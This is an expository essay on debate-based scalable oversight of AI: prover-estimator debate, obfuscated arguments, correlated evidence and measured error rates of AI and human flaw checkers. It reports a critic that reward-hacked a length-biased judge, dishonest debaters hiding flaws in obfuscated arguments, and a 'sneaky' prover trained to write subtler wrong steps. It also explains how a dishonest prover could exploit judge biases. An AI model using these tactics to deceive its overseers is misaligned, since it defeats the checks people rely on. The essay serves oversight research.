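An opponent who sometimes fails can still be very useful. If Bob spots the single bad step among 10,000 only 10% of the time, he finds it as often as 1,000 random checks would. If his failures were independent, 29 attempts would find the flaw with 95% probability. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, and when they do, more attempts add little. The extreme case is the obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the flaw.

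Bob also needs a reason to look for flaws, and in theory the game gives him one, since he wins only if Alice loses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gave a critic this incentive by setting its reward to the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. Without a length limit, the critic learned to write ever longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers and exploiting that bias was easier than finding real flaws. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a real flaw.

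That judge gave an overall verdict on a solution and its critique. In cross-examination, the verdict depends only on the judge's check of the named step, so a judge who checks it properly will reject a false accusation however well Bob argues for it.

| Condition | Random bits of an encoded proof | Random answers in a robust evaluation | One step chosen by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the rule for every step | Yes | Only for steps that a program carries out | Only for steps that a program carries out |
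| The record can't change after the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prover encodes the record | Yes | Only the part that a program checks | No |
| A false claim causes many errors | Yes, through the encoding | Yes, through robustness | No, unless judgments are noisy or Bob can't find the flaw |
| The judge's own errors | Must affect fewer checks than the gap | Must be rarer than the errors behind a false result | Must not affect the disputed step |
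| Someone has to find the flaw | No | No | Yes |

The judge's errors matter most, because an opponent who chooses what is checked can exploit them. Suppose a judge consistently objects to one sound step in a hundred. If the judge checks one random step of an honest record, Alice has a 1% chance of losing. But a record of 10,000 steps contains about 100 that this judge would wrongly reject, and a dishonest Bob can name one of them every time. If the judge also misses certain bad steps, a dishonest Alice can make her one bad step of that kind, and then even a perfect Bob can't win.

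If the mistakes are random, the judge can ask several people about the disputed step and take the majority answer. This is practical because there is only one such step. A majority vote does not correct mistakes that most people share, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgment is wrong about some questions.

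## Do arguments in ordinary language tolerate a few wrong steps?

Cross-examination works only if the opponent can find the flaw, and human debaters often can't. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues discovered this when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges (*Debate update*). Dishonest debaters at first dodged questions, used words ambiguously or combined true statements misleadingly. The researchers found a rule against each tactic, but none against obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent can't find the flaw.

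A debater can build such an argument without knowing whether her answer is right. She looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and support her answer if the judge accepts it. She then defends the sub-claim in the same way. Each time, she either ends up defending something true or gains another false assumption to build on. The finished argument is mostly correct physics with a few bad steps, and she doesn't know where they are either.

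The judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is right. One debater says that a flaw is too unlikely to matter, and the other says that there must be one somewhere. Honest arguments can look like this too. The honest argument trees in the experiments had around 30 nodes before they were half complete, and one mistake could undermine the whole conclusion. At the points where debaters disagreed most, one was almost certain of a step and the other gave it a 96% chance of being right. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%, compared with 74% if each step has a 99% chance. So a judge who can't tell 96% from 99% on a single step can't tell a weak argument from a fairly good one.

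A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob can show with a standard test that a factor exists, so he knows that one of her two claims is false. But if he could always say which one, he could factor the number. Bob defends the test by arguing that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is reliable. Alice can likewise reply that one of these steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. In this case a judge might see that errors in Bob's proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, but judges had no such clue in the physics arguments.

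Most of the conditions for cross-examination hold here. The judge can assess any single step, and at least one step is bad. But Bob cannot find a bad step with only about as much work as Alice put into the argument. He could search the entire tree, but it may be exponentially large. Random checks don't help because bad steps make up too small a share of the tree. *Debate update* points out that if there were enough computing power to check every step, debate would be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws.

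### An opponent who only gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, in which Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. After Bob has stated a probability for the main claim, each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. It may depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
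3. The judge compares Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave for the current claim. If they don't fit together, Alice gains points, provided she correctly said whether the old number was too high or too low. If she got the direction wrong, she loses points.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues with that one.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses points in the same way. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so a gain late in the debate outweighs all earlier losses.

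Suppose Alice correctly claims that an old letter is a forgery. Her three sub-claims are that the paper is too recent, that the handwriting is wrong, and that the text mentions a later event. Everyone agrees that any two are enough. Bob dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of 20%. If he then gives each sub-claim 90%, the chance that at least two hold is 97%, and Alice gains from the 77-point difference. To stay consistent, he has to give each sub-claim about 29%. Alice then picks the sub-claim about the paper, an expert confirms it, and she gains from Bob's 71-point error.

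Now suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 has no factor, splitting the possible range into 100 intervals. For simplicity, assume that exactly one interval contains a factor and that, to both debaters, each interval is equally likely to be the one. Bob gives the first interval a 99% chance of containing no factor. He adds that if the other 99 contain none, the last one must, so his numbers are consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If Alice picks the first interval and says that Bob's number is too low, she gains one point 99% of the time and loses 99 points 1% of the time, so on average she gains nothing.

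Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on the post, Irving explains that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

### What stability requires

An honest Alice can also struggle if her argument depends on too many things. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, all acceptable, and Alice says the contract is safe. Bob gives the contract only a 37% chance of being safe and each clause a 99% chance of being acceptable. These numbers are consistent, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Bob is wrong by 63 percentage points about the contract but by only one point about any clause, so Alice can gain almost nothing by picking a single clause.

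The protocol therefore needs the honest argument to be stable. Suppose the true answers to a claim's sub-claims are known, and each answer is replaced by a probability that is off by less than ε. The split into sub-claims is (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability of the main claim then changes by less than ρε. Here ε is below 1/2 and ρ is below 1, so errors shrink on the way up the tree. In an example from Brown-Cohen and Irving, someone who believes each sub-claim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with about 95%.

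The forged letter meets this condition if all three sub-claims are true. An error of 10 points in the probability of each sub-claim then lowers the probability of the main claim by only 2.8 points, less than the five points allowed for ε = 10% and ρ = 1/2. If the handwriting is genuine, the main claim needs both of the other sub-claims to hold. Giving each of those 90% and the handwriting sub-claim 0% lowers the main claim to 81%, so the argument is no longer stable. The contract is far from stable because the errors in its clauses add up.

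This condition differs from the two earlier notions of tolerance, ε-robustness and the stability that Drucker builds into a debate.

| Condition | What may go wrong | What must survive | Where the tolerance comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust computation | Any fraction ε of the answers, even if an opponent chooses them | The final result | The evaluation itself |
| (ε, ρ)-stability | The probability of every sub-claim, by less than ε | The probability of the claim above, to within ρε | The argument that an honest Alice chooses |
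| Stable debate | A small fraction of the transcript, altered by player 1 | Player 0's win when the claim is false | An error-correcting code |

The tree of majorities from the earlier section, with ten levels and 59,049 leaves, shows the difference between the first two conditions. Suppose all the true answers are "yes" and each leaf is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. About 5,900 leaves are then wrong, but the error rate falls to 2.8% one level up, 0.23% at the next level and less than 1 in 60,000 at the third, so the root is almost certainly right. But an opponent who can choose which leaves to falsify needs only 1,024 to change the root.

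Drucker can encode any debate to make it stable, provided the judge's rule is known. But encoding an argument's words can't give it (ε, ρ)-stability, because that depends on how much each sub-claim matters to the conclusion.

### The theorem and its costs

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate considers questions of length n whose complete arguments, with every step written out, may have up to nᶜ steps for some constant c. It assumes that, for nearly all questions:

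- there is an honest argument that splits into levels by a rule everyone knows;
- the argument is (ε, 1/2)-stable at every level;
- Alice can answer every sub-claim in it correctly.

An honest Alice then has an average score of at least (1 − ε)/n, however Bob plays. For any strategy of Alice's, there is also a reply by Bob that keeps her average score to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/n + η,

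where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by doing more work. So if Alice always lies, Bob can keep her score close to zero. Now suppose that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob replies as well as he can. When neither can do noticeably better, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. For ε = 1%, that is 96%. This is an average over questions, so it doesn't certify any particular answer.

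Prover-estimator debate has a large advantage over a debate in which Bob picks sub-claims at random. For n = 1,000 and arguments of n⁴ steps, a Bob who picks at random would catch a single flaw about once in a trillion debates. In prover-estimator debate, the difference between an honest and a dishonest Alice is about one part in a thousand, which training could detect after thousands of debates.

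Bob's computation must grow roughly as n³ to make η smaller than the scores at stake, which are about 1/n. The protocol therefore saves work only if the complete argument is longer than that. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and about 10⁶⁰ for 100. It counts as a constant in the theorem because q doesn't depend on n, but q is roughly c(8/ε)ᶜ. For ε = 1% and c = 4, this is about 1.6 trillion sub-claims per split, so nobody could run the protocol with these numbers.

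The proof also doesn't give Bob a practical way to find his strategy. It improves his probabilities step by step, using the true answers, which Bob doesn't have, to see where Alice could still tell his numbers from the truth. UK AISI suspects that any proof of this kind needs an exponential-time procedure and lists the question as an open problem. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough strategy.

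An honest Alice can win only if she has a stable argument. Where none exists, the protocol fails to reward some true answers, but it still doesn't reward false ones. Developers could notice this failure during training because Alice's average score would stay below the level an honest player can reach.

The practical value of the protocol depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. In her reply to the post, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She read the definition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She also didn't think the protocol solved her original physics examples, but she acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have argued badly and could have relied more on independent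 lines of evidence.

### Adding independent evidence

Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that changes with a few human answers isn't very meaningful. This is a reason to expect arguments to tolerate a few wrong steps, and it's persuasive for a conclusion such as whether a medicine works, which shouldn't depend on one reader's opinion of one study. It's less persuasive for whether a contract contains a harmful clause, since that question is meaningful even though the answer may depend on one comma.

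Redundancy can make even such an argument tolerate honest mistakes, for example when people judge a clause correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent.

| People judging each clause | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% |
| 11 | 0.03% |
| 19 | 0.0004% |

If one person judges each of the 10,000 clauses, about 1,000 verdicts would be wrong. If 19 people judge each clause and the majority decides, all 10,000 verdicts are right about 96% of the time. This takes 190,000 judgments, and a dishonest prover still has to falsify the votes on only one clause.

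The theory of prover-estimator debate uses the same idea. A problem is s-supported if, for every human judgment that an argument needs, there are s other questions whose answers also indicate the correct judgment. Each of these answers must be right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), even given the answers to all the others. The argument then replaces each original judgment with the majority of its s answers. If s is at least a constant times cᵈ for a tree of d levels, the new argument is stable for nearly all inputs. A probability of two thirds for each answer is enough if s increases by a factor of about log(n/ε).

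Adding evidence in this way makes safety depend on a new assumption. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, but taking majorities changes the question. If the pieces of evidence are not independent, most of them may support the wrong answer, and Alice may earn a high score for giving it. Developers therefore have to know that the problem is s-supported, which they cannot learn just by asking the judges more questions.

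The encoding in a PCP creates independent evidence automatically. The verifier can recover a value of a low-degree polynomial from many different sets of other points, so it can check that value in many ways. In the discussion of the post, Irving notes that one could extend any problem this way and always have plenty of independent evidence. But Alice must know the answers to the questions she is asked, and she generally couldn't answer questions about the new points. Independent evidence therefore has to come from the subject itself.

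### Reliable machines from faulty parts

The majority construction goes back to John von Neumann, who asked in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Suppose each part of a computer gives the wrong output with probability f. The builder makes three copies of every intermediate result and combines them with a majority gate, which itself fails with probability f. If each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, the output of the gate is wrong with probability

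f + (1 − 2f)(3x² − 2x³).

Without voting, faults would accumulate from part to part. With repeated voting and a fault rate f of 1%, the error rate stays near 1.03%, however deep the circuit is. If f is above 1/6, new errors appear faster than voting can correct them, and after many levels the output is no better than a coin toss. Results that guarantee reliable computation below a certain fault rate are called threshold theorems.

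UK AISI asks whether similar theorems could hold for arguments in natural language. Steps in an argument would correspond to gates, and separate lines of argument to copies. If people's mistakes were independent and rare enough, even very long arguments could be reliable.

One obstacle is that an arguer can't add redundancy by copying a step, as an engineer can by building three copies of a gate, and has to find several independent reasons for the same claim. The researcher Jacob Pfau suggests testing debates with the question of whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the textbook but the judge can't. The answer depends on one passage, and a dishonest debater could describe a different but correct proof. Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

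An argument also needs someone to do the job of the majority gate by deciding which claim each piece of evidence supports and how much it counts. In a circuit, the builder knows that the gate's three wires carry the same bit. Lawyers can likewise vote on a clause. But when an expert on paper and an expert on handwriting examine a letter, they answer different questions, and combining their reports takes a further judgment.

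Threshold theorems also usually assume that faults are random. In a debate, Alice chooses the steps and can look for ones where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts a similar problem when AI systems do research, because training will tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and the remaining ones will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. An average human error rate well below the threshold would then give little assurance that the argument's conclusion is right.

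### Evidence with a common source

Suppose the experts on the letter's paper, ink and handwriting all compare it with the same reference collection, and the collection contains forgeries. Those forgeries can make all three reports wrong, so the reports are not independent pieces of evidence.

The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* works out how correlated errors affect majority voting. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three pieces is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and more evidence reduces this further. If all the errors come from a shared blind spot, every piece is wrong in the same 1% of cases, and so is the majority, however many pieces there are. Someone who checks the pieces one at a time would measure a 1% error rate in both situations.

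The note's author is a 14-year-old who says that no specialist had checked it, but this calculation is simple and correct. The note also observes that a weak correlation limits the value of extra evidence. For m pieces whose errors have a correlation of r between any two, the average is only as precise as the average of

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.01 even a billion pieces are worth no more than 100.

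Partial correlation between errors can make a majority vote less reliable than the individual sub-claims it combines. Suppose three sub-claims are true, but each pair has a 5% chance of appearing false together, and this never happens to two pairs at once. Each sub-claim belongs to two pairs, so it appears false 10% of the time. The majority is wrong whenever any pair appears false, which is 15% of the time. With independent errors, it would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The increase from 10% to 15% is a factor of 1.5, which is the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use for their debates with random choices. (ε, ρ)-stability excludes such cases by limiting the error in each probability regardless of the earlier answers.

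A judge can look for a common source by comparing evidence on the same claim. If a blind spot affects 1% of claims, a set of 299 past claims with known answers has a 95% chance of including at least one on which all the evidence was wrong. Finding none could justify some confidence in similar cases. But this test requires known answers, and a dishonest prover could supply independent evidence until an important question comes up.

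Scientists often repeat a meta-analysis with one study left out at a time, which is a good test of whether the conclusion depends too much on any single study. But if five of nine studies use the same faulty data, removing one of the five leaves four with the same fault, and the result may hardly change. The analyst would have to leave out all five together, which requires knowing where the data came from.

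This may be harder when AI systems supply the evidence. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more closely correlated results than human researchers do. The paper also notes that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Judges with the same bias

More judges help only if most of them tend to be right. Suppose a misconception leads 60% of people to the wrong answer on a question. A single judge is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent judges is wrong about 98% of the time, because adding judges reduces the noise and leaves the misconception in place.

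*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates these two kinds of error by treating the human judge as a source of random answers. A procedure can overcome the randomness by asking the judge enough times, but it must deal with systematic errors in some other way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight, and UK AISI describes these biases as highly correlated across judges and over time.

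Rephrasing a question can expose some errors. Suppose 90% of people accept "the ink is modern", but only 40% accept "the ink is not from the period", because they are reluctant to agree with negative statements. A judge who hears both versions will notice that something is wrong. But if people share a false belief about old ink, they will give the same wrong answer to both versions.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice can exploit a systematic bias in the judge because she writes the sub-claims and chooses which one the judge sees. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in response to the post. If Bob states the true probability, he loses points when the biased judge disagrees. If he predicts the biased answer, his probabilities may be inconsistent, which also loses him points. Irving replied that a systematic bias can make even the full evaluation tree give the wrong answer, with every branch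 explored and no debate involved. A protocol that correctly reproduces the tree's answer would then be wrong too.

One possible defence, which UK AISI lists as an open problem, is to let Bob block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Bob would have to show that a question is misleading, but he must not be able to block every question that might expose him. The judge might also have the same bias.

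### Steps on which everything depends

Even an argument with plenty of independent evidence usually contains a few steps that have no backup. Before collecting evidence on whether a contract is safe for the buyer, someone has to decide what "safe" means. It could mean that the buyer can't lose money, that a court would enforce the contract, or that its terms are normal for the industry. If the debaters adopt the wrong reading, every later judgment may be correct and all the evidence independent, and the answer will still be wrong. A threshold theorem has the same limit, since it shows how to compute a given function reliably but doesn't address whether that function is the right one.

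UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one such unstable point. The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer at these points. UK AISI considers this assumption unrealistic for debates in natural language.

If an argument has only a few decisive steps and everyone knows which they are, people can check all of them. In an evaluation with 10,000 judgments, 20 of which are decisive, several experts could examine those 20 carefully while the verifier samples the rest. This works if the list of decisive steps is complete and the conclusion tolerates a few errors among the other 9,980 judgments. If the list omits a decisive step, a small random sample will probably miss it. An opponent could point out missing steps, but a dishonest prover has a reason to make a decisive step look routine.

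A complete list may be more than people need, because accidental mistakes tend to do less harm than deliberate ones. Someone who accidentally misreads "safe for the buyer" as "safe for both parties" will often still reach the right verdict, but a dishonest debater would look for a misreading that reverses it. UK AISI therefore suggests that a protocol might need less stability if it only has to prevent deliberate mistakes, but nobody has yet turned this idea into a theorem.

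## How well do local checks work on ordinary language in practice?

Checking randomly chosen steps of an ordinary-language argument works only if false conclusions rest on many bad steps and checkers reliably recognise those steps. Researchers have measured both, mostly with AI models checking mathematics or scientific papers. In nearly all of these experiments the checker reads the whole text, but the error rates still indicate how well a sampled check would work.

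### Wrong steps in proofs and expert answers

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions that three AI models had written to 80 recent olympiad problems. Over more than 500 hours, 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 of them (42%) incorrect. The researchers then had 29 AI models label the same steps. Four of them show the range:

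| Model | Incorrect steps caught | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 1.8% |

These models are from 2025, and current ones are stronger. But the table shows why a low false-alarm rate alone is little evidence of a good checker. The weaker models rarely flagged a correct step because they accepted almost every step.

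Cross-examination requires an opponent to name a bad step, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. When asked directly for the first incorrect step, GPT-5 named it in 63% of the flawed solutions.

Human experts do about as well on single sentences. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists mark every sentence in AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. They then used the sentences on which the specialists agreed to test a single expert in law and in Lojban, and the majority vote of three clinicians in surgery. These checkers caught 82% to 90% of the flawed sentences and wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of the good ones. These figures are somewhat high because they exclude the sentences on which the specialists disagreed, which made up 16% to 23% of the total, depending on the subject. In law, the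 expert's explanation matched the known flaw for only 59% of the flawed sentences.

People were worse at checking whole answers. On medical exam questions chosen because GPT-4 usually got them wrong, individual clinicians caught only 44% of GPT-4's flawed answers, though they typically spent about half an hour on each question.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Researchers can also plant errors in a finished paper and see which reviewers find them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 new preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. The errors ranged from a slip in the second decimal place to a cited conclusion that had been reversed. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and another found 81% in machine learning. Results depended heavily on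 the choice of model. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 61% of the astrophysics errors.

Some statements can't be checked from the text alone. In astrophysics, the best system caught 91% of the numerical errors, but no system caught more than 47% of the errors in what a paper said about other papers. Skepthical, which was built so that it must fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47%. A general-purpose coding agent that had the same access to the literature but never fetched a paper caught 27%. A judge who samples one sentence may therefore have to read another whole paper to check it.

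For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are percentages of flags, so they can't be compared with the false-alarm rates in *Hard2Verify*, which are percentages of good steps. If a reviewer flags one good step in a thousand and nothing else, only 0.1% of the good steps are flagged, but 100% of the flags are false.

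For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models. Combining the systems' comments also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. The best system wrote 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were justified.

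Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of 50 planted contradictions broke the flow of the surrounding text. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead used real errors that mathematicians had later corrected in their own papers. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, still missed about 40% of these after eight attempts at each paper.

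Repetition doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that all contained critical errors and accepted seven. A majority vote over five judgments didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing the model a correct solution. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra exercise whose statement was false. Human graders gave the supposed proofs zero, but AI judges rewarded them. On another faulty exercise, AI judges took marks off solvers who had correctly found a counterexample.

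### What false alarms do to a random sample

Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 1% of the steps in a text are bad, a random sample of 299 contains about three bad steps on average. The checker flags most of these, but also about 15 good steps. A sample from a flawless text produces about 15 flags too, so the verifier can't reject a text just because something in it was flagged. It has to compare the share of flags, which is p₀ = 5% for the flawless text and

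p₁ = 0.99 · 5% + 0.01 · 90% = 5.85%

for the flawed one. To tell these apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the verifier needs about

m = [1.645 · (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 7,700

checks. (In a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.) It would reject the text if the checker flagged more than about 5.4% of the steps.

The same formula gives the number of checks for the error rates that researchers measured, again for telling 1% bad steps from none:

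| Checker | Bad steps caught | Good steps flagged | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 299 |
| Lojban expert | 87% | 1.2% | 2,300 |
| Legal expert | 82% | 3.6% | 6,800 |
| GPT-5 on olympiad steps | 79% | 5.6% | 11,400 |
| Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 8.5% | 13,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad steps | 79% | 12% | 26,000 |

Some of these rates come from small samples. The Lojban expert, for example, judged only 83 good sentences, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be twice the measured rate.

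Noise also makes rare errors much harder to detect. Halving the share of bad steps doubles the number of checks needed with a perfect checker, but roughly quadruples it with the checker who flags 5% of good steps. With this noisy checker, about 120 checks are enough if 10% of the steps are bad. If one step in 10,000 is bad, the formula gives about 71 million checks, which is equivalent to reading a 10,000-step text about 7,000 times.

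These numbers hold only if the verifier knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because bad steps in the example raise the share of flags by only 0.85 percentage points. But false-alarm rates depend on who wrote the text. In the experiments of Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. That difference is about nine times the 0.85-point increase, and running more checks won't remove it.

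Having a more reliable expert examine each flagged step takes much less work. The checker then needs to look at only 332 steps for a 95% chance of flagging at least one bad one, and the expert gets about 19 flags to settle. However, the expert must be very accurate, because if they wrongly uphold even 1% of the false flags, a flawless text fails about 15% of the time.

Even honest texts usually contain errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues classed only about three as clearly false and the rest as real issues or ambiguous. Even in a formal notation that a program can check, the model with the lowest error rate in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) made an error in 3.9% of its proof steps, though many such errors are only syntax mistakes. A verifier that rejects a text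 at the first confirmed error would reject much sound work, so it also has to decide which errors matter, and that requires knowing how the rest of the argument depends on the faulty step.

### Checking a step without its context

A person who spot-checks a long argument sees the sampled step but not everything before it. Barkallah and colleagues tested how much this matters on the solutions from *Hard2Verify*. When GPT-5.4 mini was given only one step and the problem statement, it missed more errors than when it was given the whole solution, and a larger share of its flags were wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to the isolated checks because the annotators also marked steps as incorrect for relying on an earlier error, which nobody can see from the step alone.

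Their own method rewrites a proof before checking it. A model divides the proof into short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. It then checks each module separately, and a final pass determines which reported errors are real. In one olympiad solution, an early result was that a certain set can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The rewritten proof put the early result right next to the lemma, and the checker flagged the mismatch.

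With eight runs on the olympiad solutions, this method found around 90% of the incorrect steps, about as many as reading the solution directly, and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Without the final pass, it did worse than direct reading on these solutions. On a small set of research-level proofs, a stronger model using the method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had reported, compared with 54% by direct reading. About three quarters of the model's flags were correct with either method.

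Like the encoding in a PCP, this rewriting makes small pieces of a proof checkable without reading the rest. But it doesn't spread errors out as that encoding does. A proof with one bad inference becomes a set of modules with one bad module, so the model still has to check them all. The rewriting can also go wrong, for example if the model repairs a gap that it was supposed to expose.

### How many errors does a false conclusion leave?

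Counts of errors per text vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

| Texts | Average number of errors | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed olympiad solutions by AI models | About 5 | Steps that only rely on an earlier error |
| Mathematics papers with a corrected error | 1.1 | Only errors that the authors disclosed |
| Flawed research-level proofs by AI models | 1.8 | Errors that referees reported, without one system that made many |
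| Legal arguments by AI models | 4.9 flawed sentences out of 13 | Arguments for right and wrong answers |
| Surgical arguments by AI models | 2.7 flawed sentences out of 11 | Arguments for right and wrong answers |

The olympiad solutions have only about nine steps on average, so they seem to meet the condition easily. But one original mistake could account for all five incorrect steps. In that case, a judge who checks only whether each step follows from the earlier recorded answers, as in an evaluation tree, would find one bad step and accept the other four.

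Models released in early 2023 wrote the legal and surgical arguments, and they had to defend both answers to every question. The arguments contain many separate mistakes, but Recchia and colleagues report combined totals for arguments defending right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes were needed to reach a false conclusion.

The research papers are closest to the difficult case of a single bad step. Their error counts are minimums, since authors may not have noticed or mentioned every error. A random sample of a long paper could easily miss one or two errors, and even one can matter. One author corrected a lemma and reported that the main results were unchanged, but another found a mistake in a lemma and no longer knew whether the main theorem was true.

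Training can make the individual steps of a false solution look more correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model on grade-school mathematics in two roles. They rewarded it for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. They retrained the verifier in each round to tell the two apart. As training went on, people with limited time found the correct solutions easier to check but the sneaky ones harder to recognise. GPT-4 also rated a growing share of the sneaky steps as correct, so the prover had learned to use subtler flaws.

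That experiment used short problems with known answers, and the resulting model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. More recent work uses harder texts. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in their modular format from the start, so that nobody has to translate the proof afterwards.

Some errors aren't in any step. In Litvak's experiment, all seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions. The annotator instructions for *Hard2Verify* say that a proof that overlooks a case may have no concrete step to mark as wrong. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), which studies proofs that two programs behave the same way, also found individually valid claims that added up to an invalid argument. A random check can catch such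 a gap only if the record includes the step that combines the claims and the checker asks whether that step leaves anything out.

A right conclusion can also rest on bad reasoning. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to find the flaws in explanations of why a program did or didn't work. They identified the known flaw 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a bad reason, partly because the experts themselves often disagreed about what was wrong. AI judges can be better at merely noticing that the reasoning is unsound. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed closely with human experts when it looked for unsound reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics problems. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share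 of flags that are right, was 0.90.

### Contradictions between linked answers

A checker who can't tell whether an answer is right can still ask related questions and look for contradictions. Of the practical methods, this is the most similar to the linearity test, which checks whether two entries in a table sum to a third and doesn't require the correct value of any of them.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied local checks to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine that played far better than any human gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, so strong performance doesn't guarantee consistency. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal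 history.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. A trader could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats win and the other paying a dollar if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents. The researchers generated such linked questions automatically and found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This is useful because consistency can be scored immediately, while the outcome may take years.

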